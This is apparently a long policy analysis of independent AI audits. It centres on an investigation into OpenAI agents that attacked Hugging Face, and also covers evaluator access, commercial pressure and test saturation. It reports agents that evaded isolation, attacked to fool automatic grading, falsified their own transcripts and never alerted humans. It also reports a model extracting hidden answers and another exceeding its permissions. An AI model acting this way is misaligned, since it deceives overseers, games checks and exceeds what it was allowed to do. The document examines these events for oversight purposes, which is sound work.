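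METR doesn't take payment from companies for independent assessments of this kind, but it accepts free use of their models. It could probably have afforded the $400,000 worth it used here. CNBC (2026) reports that METR had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. But METR couldn't have bought the agents' records from anyone else.

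The investigators couldn't search OpenAI's systems, so they had to ask for data. They also couldn't question the model that had driven most of the attack. OpenAI said its own researchers no longer had access to it either. The investigators did speak to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit at the end of July. It first supplied about 80 transcripts, which are records of what an agent reasoned and did, then about 200 more. Its staff had picked them by searching for signs of the attack, and the investigators couldn't tell how many relevant ones were missing. After the visit, the investigators asked for a much broader set. OpenAI replied that collecting it would take substantial extra time, and the investigators agreed to continue without it as long as their report described the gap.

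During a second visit in early August, the investigators found a way to measure what they were missing. OpenAI had also given them the messages the agents had sent one another. They drew 100 of these at random and looked for the transcripts of the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the investigators found the matching transcripts for only three. OpenAI repeated the test with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

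OpenAI then invited the investigators back for two more days and gave them about 1,200 transcripts, including some they already had. This time OpenAI had selected the transcripts by a simple rule that the investigators could check. The investigators drew another 100 messages and traced 99 of them to agents in the larger set. If the set had covered only 90% of the messages, at least 99 matches would occur by chance about once in 3,000 tries, assuming the investigators had matched the messages correctly.

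The extra records changed the findings. The investigators learned only on their third visit that some agents had succeeded in falsifying parts of their own transcripts. If OpenAI had held them to the original two days, they would have missed this and based their report on less than half of the evidence.

The investigators still couldn't read most of the evidence. Many transcripts would have filled thousands of pages, so they gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack. It produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the investigators could check only some of it. While preparing one figure, it overlooked a large amount of data, and nobody noticed for some time.

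Wijk and colleagues also found that Sol tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent it was reading about. In one case, its summary didn't make clear that an agent had behaved deceptively. When they asked for a second analysis, Sol suggested that the first might have been too harsh. They never caught Sol lying, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed. Repeating some of the checks with another developer's model would have been a useful precaution. A downloadable model could have run on OpenAI's computers, so no records would have had to leave the company.

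OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, apart from a general description of the scope and terms. The private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 verbatim quotations in the public version, and the investigators paraphrased some of the others. The investigators won the right to tell readers about the redactions, and the report opens with a statement that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions. OpenAI also commented on the drafts, and the investigators changed their structure, emphasis and tone in response.

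### Two reports on the same incident

OpenAI published its own report on the same day, 26 August. The investigators hadn't seen it beforehand, and confirming its claims was outside their scope.

The two reports agree that impossible tasks in the cybersecurity test helped provoke the agents, and both found little sign that the agents were trying to deceive people, as opposed to automatic checks. OpenAI adds that no model had ever solved 22% of the tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another.

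OpenAI describes the agents' attack on Hugging Face as an attempt to find or steal the answers to the test. Wijk and colleagues concluded instead that the agents could already produce the answers and attacked mainly to learn how the automatic marking worked, so that they could fool it. METR and Redwood repeated this explanation to Fortune, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). The difference affects what OpenAI should fix, because hiding the answers better would do little to stop an agent that can already produce them.

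The reports also seem to disagree about tampering. OpenAI writes that no tampering it observed had affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. Wijk and colleagues estimate that over 7% of the transcripts they received contained falsified entries, though these were small experiments and they found no case of an agent rewriting its earlier history. Both statements could be true if the graders and monitors use different records from the ones OpenAI gave the investigators. Neither report settles this, and the investigators couldn't ask OpenAI about its statement because they hadn't read it.

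OpenAI's report covers the warning signs in much more detail. In late May, an internal team noticed agents communicating with one another and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to similar activity, and on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, staff discovered that agents had taken control of an internal system, and OpenAI took it offline. OpenAI resumed cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and the events that led to the attack began the next day.

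OpenAI deserves credit for publishing this and for admitting that some early signals could have prompted a faster response. But an auditor would want to know why the staff let the test continue on 27 June, what they knew and whether anyone objected. The outside investigators had agreed not to examine such questions, so readers have only the company's account. Forlini also points out that OpenAI didn't publish the instructions it had given the agents.

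### Was the investigation independent?

Critics object to calling the investigation independent when OpenAI controlled the scope, the records, the length of the visits and the redactions. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that six days was very little time and that the investigators had to rely on error-prone AI agents. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, so it has a conflict of interest of its own.)

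The investigators concede part of this. They write that they knew their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this affected their judgement calls when drafting, editing and redacting it. But they stand by their substantive claims.

This is a clear example of pressure to soften a finding, even though OpenAI wasn't paying a fee. An evaluator that depends on invitations can lose future access by being too frank, and for an organisation like METR that access may be worth more than money. A legal right to enter the company and see its records would remove this pressure, but paying evaluators from a public fund wouldn't.

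The investigators did, however, publish findings that were probably unwelcome to OpenAI. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had been in contact, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but the investigators found none that tried to alert a human. The investigators also discovered that the first sets of transcripts were badly incomplete, said so, and got better ones.

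Their report therefore seems to be good evidence about what the agents did during that week in July, but not about whether OpenAI should have acted sooner, because nobody had asked them to investigate that.

METR and Redwood accepted stricter terms for another, overlapping project at OpenAI. From 21 July to 11 August, each sent one researcher to examine the company's system for monitoring its agents. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI had the researchers escorted on site and gave them devices that never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got only a broad summary. The evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted, so the summary has no statement like the one at the front of the Hugging Face report.

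Other AI companies have had terms similar to OpenAI's. In its report on the AI agents used inside four companies, METR let each company approve which of its non-public information would appear.

### Three dismissals in October

Evaluators who can't search a company's systems depend on employees to tell them what to ask for. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Balesni and Korbak had both worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR and Redwood.

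KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, an NPR report, gives conflicting accounts of the dismissals. Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing any of the company's intellectual property. Korbak wrote that the only reason OpenAI gave him was the way he communicated with METR, and that it did not say what he had done wrong or put anything in writing. Wang, by contrast, said that OpenAI dismissed her for accessing an executive's email, and that she had once needed this access for her work and had been unable to get it removed.

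OpenAI's stated reason is that all three researchers had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. It told NPR that they had done so more than once and the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group, which suggests that their contact with evaluators was at least part of the complaint. OpenAI also circulated a memo in which a research leader agreed with their recommendations on outside evaluation and denied that the company dismisses people for raising concerns.

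The public doesn't know what information OpenAI meant, who received it or whether METR was entitled to see it. METR declined to comment. Almost any company might dismiss an employee who gave its secrets to outsiders without permission, so the link to METR doesn't prove that OpenAI was retaliating. But OpenAI hasn't published enough to rule out retaliation.

The dismissals could make audits harder even if OpenAI was justified. An employee asked an awkward question by an evaluator now has to guess which answer might get them fired, and the safest choice is to say very little. CNBC reports that Balesni said on X that former colleagues were afraid to speak, though this is his account and not theirs. OpenAI could reduce the uncertainty by agreeing with each evaluator in advance on what its staff may share, and by promising not to punish anyone who keeps to that agreement.

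### Anthropic's embedded evaluators

A month before the dismissals, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had pledged to bring in embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside an AI company with access to its staff and internal systems. Sam Altman promised on 12 September that OpenAI would do the same.

Anthropic turned first to Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Faculty's staff will test Anthropic's safeguards and assess whether its models behave in line with human values. Anthropic is paying for this directly. In a blog post quoted by CNBC, it said it is doing so because the work is urgent and no settled system exists for funding independent evaluation. It thinks the money should come from pooled or government sources in the long term.

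Accenture's other business with Anthropic may be worth far more than Faculty's fee. Accenture could keep Faculty's evaluators separate from the staff who manage that business, but the independence rules of Brundage and colleagues are meant to prevent this kind of overlap.

METR's arrangement with Anthropic avoids that problem. In October, CNBC reported that Anthropic was in discussions with METR and other non-profits, which planned to use their own money to test elements of embedded evaluation. In November, RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI шукає загрози у власному ШІ* reported that Anthropic had given METR's researchers the same level of access as employees. The article is about OpenAI and covers this in one sentence without giving terms, so it is weak evidence of what METR can see or publish.

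### OpenAI's agreements with four evaluators

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. It presented the agreements partly as a way to keep its commitments under the White House Accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

The table combines the reporting on Anthropic with accounts of OpenAI's agreements in Mother Jones, Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan evadir controles* (2026) and Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a commentary that quotes the announcements at length. "Not stated" means these accounts don't give the term.

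| Arrangement | Who pays | Access | Publication rights | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and Faculty | Anthropic | Not stated | Not stated | Safeguards; whether models behave in line with human values |
| Anthropic and METR | METR planned to use its own funds | Reportedly the same as employees; details not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Not stated | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records; staff chosen by OpenAI | Two reports; OpenAI may redact confidential information, but not just because it is unfavourable | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it |
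| OpenAI and METR | Not stated; METR's policy is to refuse payment for independent assessments | Saved versions of one model, its training and test records, and monitoring records | Not stated | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a second assessment is under discussion |
| OpenAI and Transluce | Not stated | Selected models, safety tests, results, documents and approved researchers | No public results about models that OpenAI uses only internally | Quality and coverage of the safety tests that OpenAI runs late in development |
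| OpenAI and Goodfire | Not stated | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Will publish some findings; OpenAI's researchers are the main audience | Monitoring and debugging training runs |

(Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model tries things and receives a reward when it succeeds.)

Apollo has the most detailed terms, and they improve on those in the 2025 contract excerpts. It can tell readers how redactions have affected its conclusions. It will also have much more time than the Hugging Face investigators did. If its team of six works full-time for four months, it will have about 500 working days in total, compared with 18 on site for the three investigators.

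But OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, and it chooses which employees Apollo may interview. If one of them tells Apollo that the company left an alarming result out of a safety report, Apollo can't publish this unless it verifies the claim independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may tell readers that OpenAI would not confirm some information and explain how that limits its conclusions, but it can't reveal what the information was.

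METR can decide what to look for, but only within a single training run, OpenAI's largest. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that METR had proposed a broader survey of how OpenAI's models misbehave. The largest run is a sensible place to start because it may well produce the most capable model, but if METR found no problems there, it would still have learned little about the company's other models.

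The limit on Transluce could matter because the model that drove most of the attack on Hugging Face was one OpenAI used only internally and never meant to release. If Transluce found that OpenAI's safety tests had missed a similar problem in another internal-only model, it couldn't tell the public.

Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. It will use its tools to help OpenAI's researchers find and correct unwanted behaviour. This could make the models safer, but it is closer to technical assistance than an external audit, because Goodfire is helping the people an auditor would examine. Zvi thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values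 its independence, but the possibility of another offer gives it a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI.

### What employee-level access would add

All three dismissed researchers said the November agreements fell short of Altman's promise. Balesni wrote that during his last week at OpenAI, he saw outside evaluators negotiating for small improvements in access. He wrote that he asked colleagues why this was necessary when Altman had already promised access like an employee's, and that nobody had a good answer.

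Zvi welcomes the agreements as a first step, and OpenAI also describes them as a first phase. He objects that they are short pilots in which evaluators can't read the company's internal chat and can talk to only some of its staff. An employee who wonders why a test result changed can search old conversations and ask whoever ran the test. An evaluator at OpenAI has to know that the result changed before asking for the records, and may not be allowed to speak to the person who ran the test.

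AI companies worry that evaluators will take their secrets to rivals, according to a Reuters report cited by CNA. In its October proposal, quoted by Mother Jones, METR asked for roughly the access that an employee studying similar questions would have. That needn't mean access to everything, since few employees have that. A company could also have evaluators work on its own premises and devices, as OpenAI did in the summer.

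Even that much access would be of limited use for questions outside the agreed scope. Zvi notes that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. The closest to such a check is a follow-on study of about eight weeks that OpenAI and Transluce plan for early 2027. It would give Transluce information on how safety test results affect OpenAI's decisions to release models.

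## Whether commercial pressure overrides internal safety findings

A company can test its models carefully, and even let outsiders check the tests, but still release a model against the advice of its own safety staff. Transluce plans a study for 2027 to address this gap in most audits.

Commercial pressure can also act before anyone gives that advice. Suppose the company in the novice experiment has promised investors a launch in March. The safety team asks to run a longer test, but a manager refuses because it would last until April, so nobody learns how well novices do with two weeks instead of one afternoon. Alternatively, the team runs the test and recommends a delay, but a vice-president changes "delay the launch" to "monitor closely after launch" before the chief executive reads it, or the chief executive reads the original wording and launches anyway.

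A chief executive can overrule a safety finding only after reading it in its original wording. If the company never ran the test, or a vice-president rewrote the advice before passing it on, the company can truthfully claim that it followed every recommendation its chief executive received.

Commercial pressure can be hard to distinguish from an honest mistake. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI wasn't monitoring the model that escaped in July because, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that its new monitoring requires computing power equal to roughly 20% of that used to run the monitored models. This requirement gave OpenAI a reason not to monitor more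 widely, but the company may simply have misjudged which models were dangerous.

Shorter tests raise the same question. According to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, the Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days. OpenAI replied that its practices were still rigorous, and its head of preparedness told reporters that automation had helped it strike "a good balance", according to The Decoder. Automation could well make a short test as thorough as a long one. An auditor could check this by running both on the same model and seeing whether the long one reveals anything more.

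### Two companies that would both rather wait

Executives may release a model too early even if they believe their safety team. Suppose companies A and B have each built a model that needs three more months of safety work. The table shows their profits in millions of dollars, with A's first.

| | B delays | B releases now |
|---|---|---|
| A delays | 100, 100 | 20, 80 |
| A releases now | 80, 20 | 50, 50 |

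If B delays, A does better by delaying too, perhaps because customers will pay more for a safer product. But if B releases now, A would lose most of its customers by waiting, so it does better by releasing too. B faces the same choice, so each would delay if it were sure the other would.

Let p be the chance that B delays. On average, A earns 20 + 80p by delaying and 50 + 30p by releasing, so delaying earns more only if p is above 60%. If A thinks B is as likely to release as to delay, A will release, even though both companies would be better off if both delayed.

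The pressure to release a model despite internal safety findings grows with the number of competitors. Suppose a developer has five rivals, and a release by any of them would take its customers. Even if each rival is 90% likely to wait, and they decide independently, the chance that all five will wait is only 59%.

B could tell A that it plans to delay, but A has little reason to believe it. B gains if A waits, whether or not B waits too, so it would make the same promise either way. An outside evaluator who could confirm that B had stopped would give A better reason to wait.

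This wouldn't be enough if releasing alone were worth 120 instead of 80, because each company would then release regardless of what the other did. A fine of 40 for releasing before finishing the safety work would make delay the better choice again. Nobody knows the real profits well enough to say which version better describes the AI industry, and executives at different companies may disagree.

### Boeing's employees and the 737 MAX

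The best-documented case of employees certifying their own company's product is that of the Boeing 737 MAX, two of which crashed. Boeing launched the airliner in 2011, after its competitor Airbus began selling a more fuel-efficient aircraft. Boeing promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, required simulator training for MAX pilots.

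The FAA has long delegated some of its checks to manufacturers' employees. It used to appoint them itself, and they reported to it directly. Under the system that applied to the 737 MAX, the FAA authorised Boeing as an organisation, and Boeing chose which of its employees would act for the regulator. Around 45 FAA staff oversaw about 1,500 of these representatives. The representatives had to judge whether Boeing's designs met the FAA's rules, while Boeing paid them and managed their careers.

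*The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, cites a survey that Boeing conducted among its representatives in 2016, at the height of certification work on the MAX. Of those who responded, 39% perceived potential undue pressure and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. A whistleblower gave the committee the results.

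The survey measured people's perceptions, and those who felt under pressure may have been more likely to respond. It doesn't show how often representatives changed a finding. But Boeing had this warning about two years before the first crash.

The MAX had new flight-control software, called MCAS, that could push the aircraft's nose down because of a single faulty sensor. The committee reports that in a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and considered the result catastrophic. At least four authorised representatives knew about this, but none told the FAA.

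In 2013 Boeing staff worried that describing MCAS as a new function might lead to more certification work and pilot training. They decided to describe it outside the company as an addition to an existing system, and an authorised representative agreed. This resembles the vice-president's edit in the earlier example, because the wording made the regulator less likely to ask questions.

In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the factory that built the 737 MAX, also warned the head of the 737 programme that tired workers were making mistakes, and urged a halt to production. The programme head had the power to act on the warning, but Boeing kept production going. Whether production faults contributed to the crashes is disputed, so we can't conclude that a halt would have prevented them.

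Giving the decision to an outsider didn't always help either. The committee found that FAA managers had sometimes sided with Boeing against the agency's own technical experts.

A law Congress passed in December 2020 requires the FAA to approve the people Boeing selects as representatives and forbids managers from interfering with their work. In 2024 an expert panel set up under that law found that Boeing had reorganised the unit to make interference harder, but that managers could still retaliate through pay and furlough decisions.

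In September 2025 the FAA let Boeing resume issuing some of the final safety certificates for individual aircraft. Boeing and the FAA issue these certificates in alternate weeks, which also lets the FAA check Boeing's inspections. If FAA inspectors regularly find more defects in their weeks, Boeing's inspectors are probably too lenient.

Safety staff at AI companies don't act for a regulator, so they have weaker formal protection than Boeing's representatives. The companies could at least copy the survey by having an outsider ask safety staff about undue pressure every year and publish the answers.

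### Who can overrule a safety recommendation

At OpenAI, the chief executive can overrule the safety staff. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) assigns a group of employees, the Safety Advisory Group, to review a model's abilities and safeguards and recommend what to do. The chief executive or a designee then makes the final decision and can accept any remaining risk. Leadership also appoints the group's members and chair, and can decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster".

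A committee of the board can demand reports about these decisions, and the board can reverse them, but directors can't reverse a decision they don't know about. The framework gives the committee "visibility into processes" but doesn't require executives to tell it whenever they reject a recommendation. An internal audit department that reports directly to the board could inform directors of these rejections.

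The framework requires OpenAI to document the group's decisions and reasoning, and employees may ask for a summary. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), written to comply with Californian and European law, also calls for a written justification whenever OpenAI accepts a risk. So someone inside the company should be able to find out if executives have overruled the group.

The independence of the group's advisers is less clear. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that at the end of July 2026 OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denies this and says its leaders on cybersecurity, biology and AI self-improvement all report to its head of safety. Neither side disputes that senior staff within existing teams now hold these responsibilities. Specialists who work closely with developers may spot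 problems sooner, but they may also find it harder to oppose a launch.

Anthropic also keeps the final decision inside the company. Before February 2026, its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer made that decision together. Under the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, staff could anonymously tell the officer if they thought the company was breaking its rules. This protected employees from their own managers, but was less useful for complaints about the officer's own decisions.

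Anthropic strengthened outside oversight in April 2026 by allowing its Long-Term Benefit Trust to request external reviews of risk reports and approve the reviewers. These powers let the Trust get a second opinion but not veto a release. The Trust can also appoint a majority of Anthropic's directors, so it could eventually replace a board that ignored the reviewers, though probably not in time to stop a particular launch.

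### What the companies may do when a rival goes first

OpenAI's framework lets it lower its safeguards if another developer releases a system with dangerous abilities and without comparable protection. OpenAI reasons that such a release could make the world more dangerous and limit how much its own safeguards can achieve. It would first have to confirm rigorously that this had happened. It could then adjust its safeguards only if it:

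- judged that doing so wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- publicly acknowledged the change;
- kept its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shared information to support this claim.

The public would therefore learn if OpenAI used the clause, but OpenAI would judge for itself whether the overall risk had increased. That condition becomes easier to meet as rivals get more careless, because if anyone can already get dangerous help from another company's model, OpenAI can argue that a second such model adds little risk.

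If two companies have the same clause, the requirement to stay more protective than the rival keeps them from repeatedly undercutting each other, because only the more careful one may relax its safeguards. However, one careless developer can still lead all the others to weaken their safeguards towards its level.

Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026, when its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* dropped a promise to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research on the most advanced systems. It also thought that a single company might be unable to meet the strictest safety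 requirements without help from governments or the rest of the industry.

This reasonably describes company A's position when it expects B to release. But a firm promise to wait is also one of the few things that could persuade B to wait. If A dropped the promise and B's estimate of the chance that A would delay fell from 70% to 50%, B would now release too. How much this matters depends on whether Anthropic's rivals ever took its pledge into account, and there is little public evidence either way.

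The new policy is also harder to audit. Under the old one, an internal auditor could have checked whether safeguards were ready and whether the company had paused. To judge whether Anthropic has a significant lead, the auditor would need to know how good its rivals' unreleased models are.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* quotes him as blaming a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". He also alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous in an environment it knew, or should have known, they could escape. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports his allegation that OpenAI assured the public its tests were under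 strict control while ignoring or missing signs that its agents were escaping.

No court has ruled on these allegations. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, says the lawsuit seems to single out the company for a problem that every major AI developer has identified. In Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he points to the technical and independent reports OpenAI has published and the safeguards it has strengthened since July. He also says the company has cooperated with the attorney general and will continue to. Bonta's office says OpenAI hasn't answered its detailed questions.

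Bonta calls the attack one of 80 known incidents. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that OpenAI told the state it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The figure is not a count of confirmed cyberattacks and, like other incident counts, is a poor way to compare companies.

The state accuses OpenAI of unfair business practices and of creating a public nuisance, which in California means harming a community or a considerable number of people. It wants the court to order changes, take away any profits from the alleged misconduct and impose a penalty of $2,500 per violation on each defendant. If the court counted 80 violations against each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000. The court might count far more, for example by treating every misleading statement as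 a separate violation, but an order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more than the penalties.

The state could prove that OpenAI's tests were unsafe without proving that commercial pressure was the reason. Managers can also ignore an alarm because they are overconfident or have seen many false alarms. OpenAI acknowledges in its report that its on-call staff advised in June that the cybersecurity test didn't need to stop. We don't know whether they were worried about a deadline.

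Jan Leike, who helped lead a safety team at OpenAI, made a similar complaint when he left in 2024, saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", as Obsolete recounts. Florida's attorney general alleged in a June 2026 lawsuit over ChatGPT that OpenAI and Altman had ignored internal and external warnings, according to SiliconANGLE's *Florida AG sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). Leike's complaint is worth taking seriously because he worked inside the company, but both accusations are general. Neither identifies a finding along with who received it and why they rejected it. The California lawsuit might produce such evidence if it gets far enough for the state to obtain internal messages and question executives under oath.

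### OpenAI's pauses and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI has also repeatedly slowed its work for safety reasons. Right after the Hugging Face incident, it stopped running its most advanced models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools that reach the internet. It restarted each kind of work only after deciding it was safe.

On 7 August OpenAI paused some work on Astra, an unreleased model that had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that internal evaluations couldn't rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", the highest level of hacking ability in OpenAI's framework.

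OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. OpenAI says meeting its new security standards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". According to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*, Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice-president of research and safety, said staff couldn't continue their work until it met the new requirements, however long that took.

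Under the framework, OpenAI will halt further development of a model with Critical abilities until it has specified adequate safeguards. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that Astra had reached that level, and described the safeguards it would require. It began releasing the model two days later. An auditor would want to know whether OpenAI had settled on those safeguards before it resumed work on Astra, or described them afterwards to fit what it had already built. The company had expected to update its framework before any model became this capable, but in August it was still planning the rewrite. None of the posts listed on OpenAI's *Safety* page from 7 October to 9 November announces a replacement.

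On 20 September a model in training used a misconfigured network to reach the internet. OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days.

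Reuters reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably stayed within its permissions. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* confirmed that the company had held the model back to meet its safety standards. This is the clearest public example of an internal safety finding stopping a major OpenAI release.

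The GPT-6.1 Astra case doesn't show what OpenAI would do if safety and profit clearly conflicted. Businesses may not want an agent that exceeds its authority, so releasing the model might have lost OpenAI customers anyway. The company also had other products to sell, and it published safety results for another model in the series, GPT-6.1 Terra, on 26 October. A harder test would be a model that customers loved but occasionally helped someone build a weapon.

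### What drove each decision

OpenAI attributes its August measures to both the Hugging Face incident and its findings about Astra. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI stressed the measures weren't simply a reaction to the incident. A company has reason to present its decisions as foresight, but the dates provide some independent evidence.

| Decision | What OpenAI had found | What had already happened in public | What record would help |
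|---|---|---|---|
| July: stop risky research runs | Its own agents had probably attacked Hugging Face | Hugging Face had disclosed the attack | Any earlier proposal to stop, and the reply |
| 7 August: pause some Astra work | Astra might have Critical hacking abilities | Other OpenAI models had attacked Hugging Face | Dated test results and the advisory group's recommendation |
| August: pause reinforcement learning for two weeks | Its monitoring and security had gaps | The same attack | The conditions for resuming, and when OpenAI set them |
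| September: stop training for 11 days | A model had reached the internet | Earlier escapes by OpenAI's agents | The alert, the order to stop and any messages about publicity |
| September: shelve GPT-6.1 Astra | The model didn't reliably respect its limits | No known incident with this model | Successive drafts of the recommendation, and the launch schedule |

A public incident in July clearly played a part in OpenAI's decision to stop work. Before it, OpenAI had seen its agents communicate without permission and take over an internal system, but these internal warnings led it to interrupt its cybersecurity tests only briefly. It stopped much more of its work after the attack became public, although the later warnings were also more serious.

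The decisions about Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra are better evidence that internal findings matter, because neither model had caused a public incident. But we can't tell whether OpenAI would have acted on the same test results a year earlier, when it faced less scrutiny. Outside pressure grew throughout this period. Attorneys general from 15 states demanded answers about the Hugging Face incident (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*), and federal officials were also investigating AI companies.

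The motives may also overlap. An attack can lead a company to run better tests, which then find problems in the next model. Executives can sincerely want to fix those problems and also to avoid a lawsuit. The reliability of internal safety work depends less on which motive was strongest than on whether the company would still act without the publicity.

A list of announced pauses can't show whether commercial pressure overrides internal safety findings, because companies have little reason to announce when they overrule their safety staff. Suppose OpenAI's advisory group recommended a delay ten times in a year and executives agreed three times. The public might hear only about the three delays, not the seven times executives overruled the group.

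An auditor could count all ten if the company had to keep every recommendation and record the decision that followed. To catch softened advice, the auditor would also need the earlier drafts and the names of the people who changed them. Tests that never took place are harder to find, but the auditor could look for refused requests for time, staff or computing power. The company could let the auditor publish the totals without revealing technical secrets.

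## Whether audits can keep pace with new models

A company can end up relying on an audit of a model it has since replaced, even if it never overrules its safety staff. An honest and competent auditor may have only a few days for testing, or may use tests that have become too easy for the latest models. The company's staff may also have been using the model for weeks before an outside auditor arrives.

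### When a test becomes too easy

METR's time horizon is a widely used measure of how much a model can do on its own. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has the model attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve showing how the model's chance of success falls as the tasks take people longer. The 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by the time people need, at which the model would succeed half the time. The model itself may work much faster.

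This works only if some of the tasks are too long for the model. Of the 228 tasks in the set METR used for most of 2026, only five take a person 16 hours or more. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. A model that can do half of all such tasks would have a 19% chance of solving at least four of those five by luck. Repeating the tasks doesn't help much, because models tend to succeed every time on some tasks and fail every time on others.

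The lengths of the longest tasks in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) are uncertain. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated how long the other 26 would take.

Cheating makes the measurement even harder. In one task, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol (2026) gives a time horizon of 11.3 hours if such attempts count as failures and more than 270 hours if they count as successes. Leaving them out gives 71 hours, with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR didn't consider any of these figures reliable. It still concluded that Sol couldn't fully automate AI research, partly because of other test results that OpenAI had shared. An evaluator whose own test stops working has to rely more on the company's evidence.

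METR has since added longer tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented the new results on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would reach a working month in about seven months. METR would then need tasks longer than a month, and timing even one person on one task would take more than a month.

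Tests in other fields have the same problem. SecureBio (2026), a non-profit that tests models' knowledge of biology, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 outscored every human expert on the group's question-and-answer tests. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, which examines what models can do without writing out their reasoning, found that Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of 37 tests, while GPT-5.5 did so on four. The researchers had earlier predicted, using data up to April 2026, that the time horizon for such tasks could exceed seven minutes by 2028. They now estimate that Astra's is probably 15 to 40 minutes. An auditor who had designed new tests around the earlier forecast would already need harder ones.

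If a model fails an easy test of a dangerous ability, the auditor has some reason to think it is safe in that respect. But a nearly perfect score doesn't let the auditor tell whether the model is slightly or vastly more capable than the test requires.

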